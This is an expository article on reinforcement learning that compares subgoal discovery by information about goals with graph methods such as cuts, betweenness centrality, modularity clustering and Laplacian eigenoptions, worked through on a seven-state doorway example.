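# Subgoals from information and subgoals from the state graph: a comparison

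## Subgoals, state graphs and information: the background

A subgoal is an intermediate state worth reaching on the way to many different goals. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn how to act from rewards, look for subgoals because they let an agent solve a long task in pieces and reuse the pieces. The standard example is a doorway between two rooms, which an agent must go through to get from any spot in one room to any spot in the other.

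There are two quite different reasons to call the doorway a subgoal. One is based on the shape of the space, because many shortest paths cross the doorway and blocking it separates the rooms. The other is based on what the agent needs to know. In *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, van Dijk (2013) describes an agent heading for a goal in the next room. Until it reaches that room, it only needs to know which door leads to the goal. Once it is through the door, that knowledge is useless, and it needs to know where in the room the goal is. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) presents this account as an alternative to the usual method of extracting subgoals from the graph of possible moves. Both accounts identify the doorway as a subgoal in a plain two-room layout, so we can't use this stock example to decide between them. To find examples that distinguish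 them, we need exact definitions of the space, the tasks and the information.

### Markov decision processes and the state graph

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of methods that break tasks into parts, defines an MDP by five items: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R$ that the agent receives after each action, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

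A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy that maximises the expected value of

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The state graph keeps only part of this model. Its vertices are the states, and it has an edge from $s$ to $s'$ exactly when some action can bring the transition about:

$$(s, s') \in E \iff \sum_{a} p(s' \mid s, a) > 0.$$

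A state graph omits rewards. It also represents a move that works once in a hundred tries with the same kind of edge as a move that always works, though some graph methods include the probabilities as edge weights. A learning agent usually has to build the graph from transitions it has recorded, so the graph lacks regions the agent has never visited.

Since a subgoal is supposed to help with many goals, van Dijk uses a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, in which only the reward function changes with the goal $g$. In his grid of rooms, every cell serves as a goal in turn. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal cell, which gives 0, so the best policy takes a shortest path. The policy depends on both the state and the goal, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, and its overall quality is an average over goals, weighted by the goal distribution $p(g)$.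 Because $g$ is only an index on reward functions, a goal can also be a task such as collecting more food or staying away from some state.

All the tasks in such a family share one state graph, so a criterion computed from the graph alone returns the same subgoals no matter which goals are common or rare. A criterion that measures information about the goal also depends on the goal distribution $p(g)$.

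### Options, and why anyone wants subgoals

To use a subgoal, an agent needs a way to reach it. The usual formalism is the option, a multi-step behaviour that an agent can choose as if it were a single action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three components: an initiation set $I$ of states where the option may start, a policy $\pi$ to follow while it runs, and a termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option may start wherever a door is present, the policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

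The hard part is choosing a subgoal $b$, since any subgoal can be turned into an option almost mechanically. In the simplest recipe that Klissarov and colleagues give, the agent receives an artificial reward of 1 for reaching $b$ and learns a policy that maximises this reward. The option can start anywhere and stops at $b$.

Knowing a subgoal in advance can greatly reduce the search needed for planning. With four actions per step there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences of ten actions. A planner that already knows a state the route should pass through at the halfway point can search for the two halves separately, which leaves $2 \times 4^5 = 2{,}048$ sequences. Real planners search more efficiently than this, but they still benefit from subgoals. Sutton and colleagues tested the effect in a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. They wrote eight options by hand, two per room,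 each leading to one of the room's two exits. They then planned by value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps over all states and recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options gave accurate values for the rooms next to the goal after one sweep and for the whole grid after two, whereas with single-step actions correct values spread outward from the goal by only one cell per sweep.

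That was a favourable case, as they point out, because the goal was the end point of some of the options. When they moved it to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, since they lead only to hallways. Options and single-step actions together still gave a close approximation everywhere by the fourth sweep, by which time single-step actions alone would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal.

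The experimenters themselves chose the hallways as subgoals, so the result shows that hallways make useful subgoals but not which property of a hallway makes them useful. Sutton and colleagues also cite a finding that adding options can slow value iteration if the initial estimates are too optimistic.

Subgoals help with exploration as well as planning. An agent that moves at random rarely leaves a room, but one that can reliably reach the doorway will discover the next room even if it moves at random afterwards. Subgoals also transfer between tasks, because the skill of reaching the doorway is useful wherever the goal is in the second room. Klissarov and colleagues list all of these benefits but acknowledge that discovering the structure can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. Discovering it makes sense mainly when the agent will face many tasks and can reuse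 what it learns. A fixed set of options may also exclude the best policy, which single-step actions can always express. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires that an abstraction still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and reduce planning or learning time. The hallway options alone fail the first requirement when the goal is in the middle of a room.

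### Measuring information in bits

The informational account needs a unit for "what the agent has to know", and Shannon's information theory supplies one. The entropy of a random variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

The entropy of a goal's location is 3 bits when the goal is equally likely to be in any of eight cells, and 0 when its location is certain.

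Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Suppose the goal is in one of two rooms with equal probability and a signal names the right room 90 per cent of the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469, so the signal carries 0.531 bits about the goal. The measure is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

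Conditional mutual information, finally, is what $X$ tells about $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z).$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y|Z)$ can be smaller than $I(X;Y)$ if $Z$ already provides some of the information that $X$ and $Y$ share. Less intuitively, it can also be larger. van Dijk illustrates this with the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 only when its two binary inputs differ. The same effect occurs when an agent's starting room and goal room are chosen independently from two rooms, each with probability one half, and the agent stays if they match and crosses if they differ. On its own, the goal's room gives 0 bits of information about the action. Once the agent's room is known, the goal's room determines the action and so gives 1 bit.

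This is why measures of goal information condition on the current state. The key quantity is $I(G; A \mid S)$, the information the goal gives about the action when the current state is known. This quantity underlies relevant goal information, which *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) introduced as the amount of information an agent must maintain about its goal.

A warning about vocabulary belongs here, because the word "bottleneck" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. A bottleneck state is a place, such as a doorway, that joins regions which have many links inside and few between them. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing data. Given a variable $X$ that helps to predict $Y$, it looks for a shorter summary $\tilde{X}$ that discards as much of $X$ as possible while keeping what $X$ says about $Y$. In symbols, it minimises

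$$I(X;\tilde{X}) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X};Y),$$

where $\beta$ (here just a number, not the termination condition of an option) sets how much the prediction is worth. The method needs no states, no graph and no doorways, and would run just as well on a table of word counts. Confusion comes easily all the same, since van Dijk applies the information bottleneck to the goals of an agent that walks through rooms full of bottleneck states.

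### An example with seven states

Grids of rooms are good for pictures and bad for checking arithmetic. Seven states are enough to work out each criterion by hand:

```
a1             b1
 | \         / |
 |  a3--D--b3  |
 | /         \ |
a2             b2
```

The states a1, a2 and a3 form one triangle, b1, b2 and b3 form another, and the doorway D connects only to a3 and b3. The graph has eight edges, three in each triangle plus a3–D and D–b3. The agent can cross every edge in both directions. At each state it has one action for each neighbour, and that action always moves it there. All edges have equal weight, and any state can be a goal.

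There is exactly one shortest path between any two states. For example, the shortest path from a1 to b2 is a1, a3, D, b3, b2, which takes four steps, the most that any shortest path in the graph requires. Each combination of current state and goal therefore has exactly one best action. This makes the calculations simpler than they would be for a grid, but it also makes the graph less typical of one. In an open room on a grid, many equally short routes connect opposite corners, so the results depend on how the agent chooses among them.

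D has two neighbours, like the four outer states, while a3 and b3 have three each, so its number of neighbours does not set it apart. D is the doorway because of how the rest of the graph is connected around it, or because of what an agent has to know when it gets there.

### What it means for two criteria to agree

"The two methods find the same subgoals" can mean at least three things, and they come apart even on seven states.

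The weakest claim is that both criteria mark the same states. Most criteria give every state a score, and the researcher then picks a cut-off. Suppose one criterion scores the doorway D highest, the states on either side of it, a3 and b3, slightly lower, and the outer states far lower, while another scores a3 and b3 equal highest and D just below them. A researcher who keeps the best three states gets the same set from both criteria and may well report agreement. A researcher who keeps only the states with the top score gets D from the first criterion and a3 and b3 from the second.

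Requiring the same ranking of states is a stricter test. It does not depend on the cut-off, and it is the right test when an agent can use only a few options and has to take the best ones first.

Criteria can also agree on regions, meaning how they divide the space. Deleting D leaves the two triangles. Deleting a3 separates a1 and a2 from the other four states, which is a different division even though a3 is right next to D. Criteria can also agree on regions without agreeing on subgoals. Some methods group the states into clusters and build options that lead from one cluster to another, without singling out any state. Such a method might return the two triangles, with D attached more or less arbitrarily to one of them, which is almost the same division that deleting D gives.

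Published comparisons do not always specify the kind of agreement they report. For example, van Dijk writes that his informational transition points tend to coincide with the subgoals of the graph tradition. His claim is about which states stand out on a map of rooms, and the two criteria might still rank those states differently.

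## Subgoals as states that many shortest paths cross, or that join separate regions

Graph methods for finding subgoals grew out of a simple idea about experience: a state that turns up in successful attempts at a task, and not in failed ones, is probably worth reaching on purpose. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, made a method out of this idea. Klissarov and colleagues write its score for a state $s$ as

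$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \prod_{i} f_i(s) \; \prod_{j} \bigl(1 - h_j(s)\bigr),$$

where $f_i(s)$ is the fraction of the $i$-th successful trajectory (the list of states visited in one attempt) that consists of visits to $s$, and $h_j(s)$ is the same fraction for the $j$-th failed trajectory. States that score above a threshold become subgoals.

Suppose an agent in the seven-state example starts at a1 and has to find a goal at b1. One attempt succeeds by the route a1, a3, D, b3, b1. Another wanders through a1, a2, a1, a3, a2 until time runs out. The doorway D then scores 1/5 × 1 = 0.20, ahead of a3 at 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.16 and a1 at 0.12, while a2 scores 0. But b3 and the goal b1 also score 0.20 because the failed attempt never reached them, so the formula alone can't distinguish the doorway from the states the agent has to pass through after it.

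*Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008) points out two further limits. The agent must solve the task at least once, and typically many times, before it has any successes to compare. It also never finds a bottleneck that isn't on the way to this particular goal. Stolle and Precup had dealt with the second limit in 2002 by pooling trajectories from many tasks with different starts and goals, but their method first needs the optimal policy for each task. Şimşek and Barto observe that as the number of tasks grows, the subgoals found by this method come to resemble their own, which they compute from the state graph without solving any task.

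### Cutting the graph

One way to use the graph is to look for the cheapest place to break it in two. In 2002 Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Q-Cut*, had the agent build a map of the states it had visited and searched that map for bottlenecks with a max-flow/min-cut algorithm. The idea is to treat travel from a start $s$ to a goal $g$ as a flow through pipes. By a classical theorem, the largest possible flow equals the total capacity of the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates $s$ from $g$. In the version that Klissarov and colleagues give, the capacity of an edge comes from its transition probabilities, so dividing the states into a set $U$ that contains $s$ and a remainder that contains $g$ costs

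$$\mathrm{Cut}(U, \bar U) = \sum_{i \in U,\; j \notin U} \; \sum_a p(j \mid i, a).$$

The subgoals are the states at the far ends of the severed edges.

There are 32 ways to divide the seven states so that a1 and b1 fall on opposite sides. Two of these divisions achieve the minimum cut value of 1. One severs a3–D and the other severs D–b3, so the subgoal is D or b3, depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie. An extended version of Q-Cut splits the map at the bottleneck and looks for further bottlenecks inside the pieces. Menache and colleagues report significant improvements in learning, mostly in its early phase.

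Counting only the severed edges has an awkward side effect. A corner cell of a grid has two neighbours, so it costs less to cut off that one cell than to cut through a doorway three cells wide. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, therefore used the normalized cut, a measure from image segmentation that penalises lopsided divisions. For a division of the states into blocks $A$ and $B$,

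$$\mathrm{NCut}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(B,A)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)},$$

where $\mathrm{cut}(A,B)$ is the total weight of the edges that lead from $A$ to $B$, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the total weight of all edges that start in $A$, wherever they end. If the weights are counts of the moves an agent has made, each fraction estimates the probability that the agent leaves its block in one step. A low value means that the agent tends to stay where it is on both sides.

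In the seven-state graph, each two-way link counts as two edges of weight 1, one in each direction. Seven edges start in the left triangle and nine start elsewhere, and one edge crosses between the two groups in each direction. Cutting a3–D therefore gives 1/7 + 1/9, or about 0.25. Cutting D–b3 gives the same value by symmetry, and every other division gives a higher one. For example, separating a1 and a2 from the rest gives 2/4 + 2/12, about 0.67, and isolating D gives 2/2 + 2/14, about 1.14. D is an endpoint of the cut link in both of the best divisions, while a3 and b3 are endpoints in one each.

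Finding the best normalized cut is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph, and Şimşek and colleagues approximate the cut with an eigenvector of a matrix built from the graph. Their method, L-Cut, never builds the full graph. The agent makes a small graph from its last 500 or so moves, cuts it, and, if the cut value is below 0.05, records the endpoints of the cut edges as "hits". A state becomes a subgoal only after it has appeared in more than ten of these small graphs and has been a hit in over a quarter of them. L-Cut needs this repetition because even a random walk in an empty square room sometimes leaves a trail with a thin middle. The amount of computation in each round depends on the length of the trail and not on the number of states in the world, whereas Q-Cut's computation grows with the cube of the number of states visited.

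In a grid of two rooms, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials. It was the doorway in 34 trials and a cell next to the doorway in the other 16. This is roughly what we would expect from the two tied cuts of the seven-state graph. Agents with these subgoals learned the task much faster than an agent with only single-step actions, and random subgoals didn't help.

Şimşek and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for cutting small graphs. They describe an open grid with one extra link that joins two distant cells. The ends of the link are useful places because only the link connects their surroundings in one step. The best normalized cut of the whole grid has 22 cells along its border, only two of which are the ends of the link, and any cut that severs the link will have many irrelevant cells beside it. A small graph made from a trail that uses the link could isolate it. They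 illustrate this with a drawing of a hypothetical trail, but ran their experiments in other environments.

### Counting shortest paths

Şimşek and Barto's 2008 proposal drops the division into regions altogether. They hold that the useful subgoals are the states that are pivotal for getting around efficiently, and they score a state $v$ by

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}.$$

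The fraction is the share of the shortest paths from $s$ to $t$ that go through $v$. The weight $w_{st}$ sets how much each pair $(s, t)$ counts toward the score. If three of the six shortest paths between two cells go through $v$, that pair adds half its weight to the score. With all weights equal to 1, the formula is betweenness centrality, which sociologists devised to find influential people in networks.

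Rewards can affect this calculation through the path weights and the edge lengths. The path weight $w_{st}$ represents how important the trip from $s$ to $t$ is to the agent, and Şimşek and Barto suggest setting these weights from the reward function or from a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Each edge's length is the expected cost of the move, and these lengths determine which paths are shortest.

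A state is a subgoal if its betweenness is a local maximum, meaning that no state one step away has a higher value. A threshold would give the agent a cluster of nearly identical skills around every doorway, because neighbouring states tend to have similar scores. An earlier technical report, *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills* (Şimşek and Barto, 2007), needed an extra filtering step to remove such duplicates. The report also scored states separately for each start state. Adding up these scores over all start states gives betweenness.

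In the seven-state example, the scores depend heavily on which trips count. Only a3, D and b3 lie between the endpoints of any shortest path, so the four outer states score 0 in every row.

| Trips that count, each with weight 1 | a3 | D | b3 | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of states, counted once | 8 | 9 | 8 | D |
| Trips that end anywhere in the right triangle | 6 | 9 | 8 | D |
| Trips that end at b1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | b3 |
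| Trips that start at a1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | a3 |

In the first row, D's 9 comes from pairing the three states on one side with the three on the other. The 8 for a3 comes from pairing a1 and a2 with the four states beyond a3. D still ranks first if every goal lies in the right triangle, as long as the three states there are equally likely goals. If b1 is the only goal, b3 becomes the best subgoal. Weighted betweenness can therefore change with the goal distribution even when the graph stays fixed.

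Computing betweenness for all $n$ states of a graph with $m$ edges takes time proportional to $nm$ if all edges have the same weight, and to $nm + n^2 \log n$ if weights vary. In a grid, the number of edges is roughly proportional to the number of cells, so doubling the grid's area roughly quadruples the computation time. The agent also needs to know the entire graph.

### What betweenness picks out in five domains

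The first test domain, Rooms, is a grid with two rooms and a doorway. The local maxima are the two cells on either side of the doorway, which score slightly higher than the doorway itself, whereas in the seven-state example the doorway scores higher. Let each room have $n$ cells, with the doorway as a separate cell between them. The doorway lies between only the $n^2$ pairs that have one cell in each room. The cell just inside a room lies between the $n-1$ other cells of its room and the $n+1$ cells beyond it, which makes $n^2 - 1$ pairs. When each room is a triangle, as in the seven-state example, these pairs make up the whole score, so the cell scores 8 and the doorway 9. In an open room, the same cell also lies on shortest paths that never leave the room, such as the one from the cell above it to the cell below it along the wall, and these extra paths raise its score above the doorway's.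 The same pattern appears in the 2007 report, where the best-supported subgoals in a grid of four rooms were the eight cells that flank the four doorways.

So betweenness, taken strictly, doesn't select the doorway in the standard doorway example. This hardly affects an agent's performance, since a skill that leads to the cell in front of the door is about as good as one that leads into it. But it matters for any claim that betweenness and another criterion pick the same states.

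In Shortcut, an open grid with one additional long-range action, the maxima are the two cells that this action connects.

Taxi is a 5 × 5 grid with four marked squares, where a taxi picks up passengers at one square and delivers them to another. Şimşek and Barto used a version in which a new passenger appears after each delivery. Every path from one passenger's journey to the next must therefore include a delivery, and deliveries are the highest maxima. Lower maxima include reaching the passenger, reaching the destination, and two squares that act as gaps in the grid's internal walls. People who program skills for Taxi by hand choose much the same subgoals.

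In Playroom, where states aren't mainly places, an agent with an eye, a hand and a marker interacts with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a music button and a toy monkey. The bell frightens the monkey if it rings while music is playing. The state graph has six clusters, one for each possible combination of light, music and monkey, and betweenness is highest at the states that link neighbouring clusters. The resulting skills include switching on the light and frightening the monkey.

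For Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave weight 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. On the highest-scoring board, the agent is about to move and can create a fork (two threats at once) in either of two ways. Nine other maxima also allow an immediate fork. The remaining maxima are trivial boards one move from a win.

It is impressive that one formula, with no knowledge of taxis or board games, picks out doorways, deliveries, light switches and forks. Şimşek and Barto also tested whether these subgoals help an agent learn. One agent had only single-step actions, a second also had skills for reaching the betweenness maxima, and a third, the control, had skills for reaching randomly chosen states. Both sets of skills had the same number of subgoals, and each skill could start from the same number of states. In Rooms, Shortcut and Playroom, each agent faced 100 tasks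 with random goals. The betweenness skills greatly improved on single-step actions, while the random skills helped only in some cases, and by much less. Results were similar in Taxi, where they averaged 100 runs of a single ongoing task.

The control matters because even random subgoals help. In the four-room grid of the 2007 report, they improved learning "remarkably" over single-step actions, though less than the chosen subgoals did. So some of the benefit of a subgoal comes from being able to make a long, purposeful move, whatever its destination. The same report found that agents learned faster when their skills could start from more places, with the subgoals essentially unchanged. Without a matched control, researchers can easily credit the choice of subgoal with gains that have other causes.

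Tic-Tac-Toe adds little evidence that an agent learns faster with these subgoals, though it is better evidence that the formula finds sensible states. Most boards can't be reached in any particular game, so the agent had a single skill that aimed for any of the ten fork positions. Şimşek and Barto set the skill's initial value high so that the agent would try it often. They had no random control because it wasn't clear what a fair one would be.

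### Why lying between may be more basic than joining regions

All of this would be a minor technical preference if cuts and betweenness always agreed. Şimşek and Barto give three cases where they don't.

Shortcut is one example, for the reason the L-Cut paper had already noted. An open grid with a single extra link does not have two regions that are densely connected inside but weakly joined to each other. Without the link, the agent could still walk anywhere, only more slowly. But many shortest paths use the link, so its ends have high betweenness.

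Cuts are also reported to fail on Tic-Tac-Toe. Each turn adds a mark, so play never returns to an earlier position, and there is no region where an agent would stay for long before leaving through a narrow passage. A fork position is special because winning games pass through it. The path weights capture this directly, whereas an unweighted cut treats paths to a loss the same as paths to a win.

The third case is the clearest because the connections are completely uniform. Şimşek and Barto built a grid with two kinds of terrain, where an action costs 0.001 if it starts on a light square and 0.1 if it starts on a dark one. Nothing blocks the agent, but the lowest-cost routes pass through two gaps in the dark terrain, and these gaps are the two local maxima of betweenness. They are useful subgoals for the same reasons that doorways are. A method that considers only which squares are adjacent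 will not find them.

To find the gaps, they used an incremental algorithm that, like L-Cut, works on small graphs. Every 1,000 moves of a 40,000-move random walk, the agent built a graph from the latest moves and found the states where betweenness was a local maximum. A state became a subgoal if it had appeared in at least ten of these graphs and was a local maximum in at least a fifth of them. In 100 trials the algorithm identified the gaps, using graphs that averaged only 224 states. On the same grid, L-Cut and a related method based on novelty found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial, and those were in random places.

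From these cases Şimşek and Barto conclude that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and destinations. Separating two regions is one way for a state to lie between many such pairs, so cuts often find the right states, but only indirectly. This is the strongest form of the graph view because it explains why cuts work when they do and also handles cases where they fail.

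The terrain example is less damaging to cuts than it first appears. Betweenness succeeds there because the edge costs include the rewards. A cut could also register the dark terrain as a boundary if its edge weights reflected cost, with high-cost moves counting as weak links. It would still mark squares all along that boundary and not just the gaps, so betweenness would keep some of its advantage. The argument for betweenness also has a gap, because a state can be pivotal for travel between many pairs of states without being the best one for an agent to aim for when learning or planning. Klissarov and colleagues write that, with few exceptions, it is not well understood how targeting bottlenecks contributes to higher reward or faster planning.

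### Regions at several scales, and graphs too large to sample

Graph partitioning has since made a comeback, and with Şimşek among its advocates. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state graph into clusters $c_1, \dots, c_k$ so as to maximise its modularity,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( e_{ii} - \rho\, a_i^2 \right),$$

where $e_{ii}$ is the share of all edges that lie inside cluster $i$, $a_i$ is the share that touch cluster $i$ at one end or both, and the resolution parameter $\rho$ sets how strongly the measure favours small clusters. With $\rho = 1$, the best division of the seven-state example attaches D to one triangle and leaves the other on its own, and it makes no difference which.

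The Louvain algorithm looks for divisions of the state graph with high modularity. Every state starts as its own cluster. The algorithm moves states into neighbouring clusters as long as modularity rises, then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process. This produces nested levels of clusters, which in a building might range from small patches of floor to whole wings. For each pair of neighbouring clusters, an option starts anywhere in one and stops on entering the other. The options at each level are built from those at the level below. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the top-level options move the largest disc to another pole, and lower-level options move smaller discs.

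In six environments, Evans and Şimşek compared this hierarchy with several alternatives, including eigenoptions, which follow eigenvectors of the state graph, and options that lead to local maxima of betweenness. The Louvain agent learned clearly faster than all of them except in Towers of Hanoi, where no method did much better than single-step actions. In an office building with 2,537 states, some of the other agents learned nothing. The hierarchy also grows slowly with the size of the environment, and had only eight levels for a thousand-floor office with about a million states.

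This result does not rule out betweenness as an account of subgoals. The Louvain agent had skills at several time scales and the betweenness agent at only one, and when Evans and Şimşek restricted the Louvain agent to a single level, it lost part of its advantage. Their six environments also include neither Shortcut nor the grid with two kinds of terrain, and they give every edge the same weight, so the experiments do not answer the objections of 2008. Evans and Şimşek describe the various accounts of useful skills as not necessarily competing.

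In the main experiments, every method received the complete state graph in advance. In the small Rooms environment, an agent that had to build the graph as it went learned only slightly more slowly. The graph is much harder to build when there are several agents, because each state must specify every agent's position. On a map with 50 cells, one agent has 50 possible positions, while three agents have 125,000 possible combinations of positions.

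*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies a game in which four agents must block laser beams for one another to reach the exit, and crossing a laser earns no reward. Two leading methods that use reward to find subgoals did no better than methods without subgoals. With a reward added for each crossing, all the methods solved the task. A criterion that finds bottlenecks from the graph alone ought to be well suited to this game, since it doesn't need the missing rewards.

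Molinghen and Lenaerts adapted L-Cut to several agents and tried it on a very simple map with one obvious bottleneck, using a million steps of random exploration. The method worked very well with one agent. With two, the bottleneck was still visible but fainter, and with three it was no longer visible. Computing time rose exponentially with the number of agents. The test covers one method on one map and appears in supplementary material that may not have been peer reviewed, but their explanation is convincing. There are so many joint states that the agents hardly ever return to the same one within an episode. The small graphs therefore contain long strands with few cross-links, and a cut almost anywhere along a strand gets the same score.

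This failure comes more from sampling than from the criterion. If the agents move independently and don't get in each other's way, the chance that one of them crosses the doorway at a given step is the same wherever the others stand. The full joint graph would therefore still have, for each agent, a cut that transitions rarely cross. But no agent could collect that graph, and the doorway in it becomes many states, one for every arrangement of the other agents. A method that scores states one at a time has to discover each of them separately.

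## Subgoals from the eigenvectors of the state graph

L-Cut used an eigenvector only to approximate the best normalized cut quickly. Other methods build options from the eigenvectors themselves. These methods can start from nearly the same vector, but their first options take the agent past the doorway and terminate at the far ends of the graph.

### What the graph Laplacian measures

The graph Laplacian is the matrix $L = K - A$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of states that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair, and $K$ is a diagonal matrix that lists each state's number of neighbours. If we give every state $s$ a number $f(s)$, then

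$$f^\top L f = \sum_{(s,s') \in E} \bigl(f(s) - f(s')\bigr)^2,$$

with each two-way edge counted once. The result is small when neighbouring states have similar numbers.

An eigenvector $e$ of $L$ is a list of numbers that $L$ only rescales, so that $Le = \lambda e$. If $e$ has length 1, its eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the sum above, so the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues change least along the edges. The vector that gives every state the same number always has the lowest eigenvalue, 0. In a connected graph, the second eigenvector is the smoothest one that varies between states.

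We can find it by hand for the seven-state example. By symmetry, give a1 and a2 the value 1, a3 the value $x$, the doorway D the value 0, and the right triangle the same values with minus signs. The eigenvector equation at a1 is $1 - x = \lambda$, and at a3 it is $3x - 2 = \lambda x$. Together they give $\lambda^2 - 4\lambda + 1 = 0$, whose smaller root is $\lambda = 2 - \sqrt{3} \approx 0.27$. In the order a1, a2, a3, D, b3, b1, b2, the eigenvector is

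$$(1,\; 1,\; 0.73,\; 0,\; -0.73,\; -1,\; -1).$$

The values hardly change within a triangle, and 79 per cent of the total squared change occurs on the two edges at D. A method that cuts the graph splits the states by the sign of their values. The sign changes at D, which has the value 0 and so could go with either triangle. The minimum cut and the normalized cut produced the same tie.

### Eigenoptions

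*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) uses the size of the values instead. It turns each eigenvector $e$ into an option, now called an eigenoption, in four steps.

1. Compute the eigenvectors of the Laplacian and take them in order of increasing eigenvalue.
2. Ignore the task's own reward and pay the agent the change in $e$ over each transition, $r(s, s') = e(s') - e(s)$.
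3. Find the policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. The agent also has an extra action, *terminate*, which is worth 0.
4. End the option wherever no ordinary action has a positive value, and let it start in every other state.

They then repeat the last three steps with $-e$, since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Each eigenvector gives two options that lead in opposite directions.

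Machado and colleagues prove that every eigenoption stops somewhere if the number of states is finite and $\gamma < 1$. The reason is easy to see once we add up the rewards along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and rearrange them:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \bigl(e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)\bigr) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t e(s_{t+1}) \;-\; e(s_0).$$

The first term on the right is a weighted average of the values the agent will meet later. At the state with the highest value, this average cannot exceed $e(s_0)$, so the agent gains nothing by continuing. A lower $\gamma$ puts more weight on the next few states, so the option may stop at a local maximum.

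In the seven-state example, the option for $-e$, started at a1, receives rewards of 0.27, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27 for the moves to a3, D, b3 and b1. It passes through D because the next move still has a positive reward, and it stops at b1 or b2. The option for $e$ stops at a1 or a2. So neither option ends at the doorway, even though $e$ locates the doorway when it is used to cut the graph.

The next eigenvector, with eigenvalue $3 - \sqrt{2} \approx 1.59$, has its most extreme value at D. Its values are 1 for the four outer states, −0.59 for a3 and b3, and −2.83 for D, so D is the highest point when the sign is reversed. In a grid of four rooms, Machado and colleagues likewise found that the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at the entrance to a doorway. In an open room, which has no bottleneck, they got options that lead to the corners.

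(Their experiments used the normalized Laplacian, $K^{-1/2} L K^{-1/2}$, which adjusts for the number of neighbours. In the seven-state example it raises a3 to 0.93 of the outer states' value and leaves the end points where they were.)

### Do doorway options help an agent explore?

Machado and colleagues introduced diffusion time to compare the two kinds of option. It is the expected number of steps a random walk takes to get from one randomly chosen state to another. They compute it by making each state the goal in turn, working out the expected time to reach it from every other state, and averaging. The random walk selects each available single-step action or option with equal probability.

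The seven-state example is small enough to solve exactly. In the table below, an option counts as one decision however long it runs, and a state counts as reached only if a decision ends there. When an eigenoption could end at either of two outer states, it ends at each with probability one half.

| Options added to the single-step actions | Decisions to reach an outer state | To reach a3 or b3 | To reach D | Average over all pairs |
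|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 14.7 |
| Go to D, from anywhere else | 15.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| The two eigenoptions of the second eigenvector | 5.2 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 7.9 |

The eigenoptions give the lower average, but they more than double the time it takes to reach the doorway because they keep carrying the agent past it. The doorway option also lengthens the trip from a2 to its neighbour a1, from an average of 5.3 decisions with single-step actions to 10, because the agent keeps returning to D before it has finished exploring the triangle.

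In a triangle, that drawback is smaller than the gain from faster crossings. In the four-room grid, it is larger. Machado and colleagues found that adding only doorway options made the diffusion time longer than with single-step actions alone. Each cell there has four actions and one option that leads to the nearest doorway. The chance of making ten decisions in a row without picking the option is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, and those ten moves would still have to go the right way to reach a far corner.

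Eigenoptions also made exploration worse at first. The diffusion time fell well below that of single-step actions only after the agent had enough eigenoptions that they ended in many different places. Where the options ended also mattered. Machado and colleagues tried 24 sequences of options that led to random states, and most raised the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had an option for nearly every state.

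These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence that doorways make good subgoals. Value iteration evaluates every action at every state, so an extra option can provide a shortcut without removing any other route. A random walk, however, chooses each option as often as any other available action. Machado and colleagues draw this distinction and conclude that options can speed up planning but still hinder exploration.

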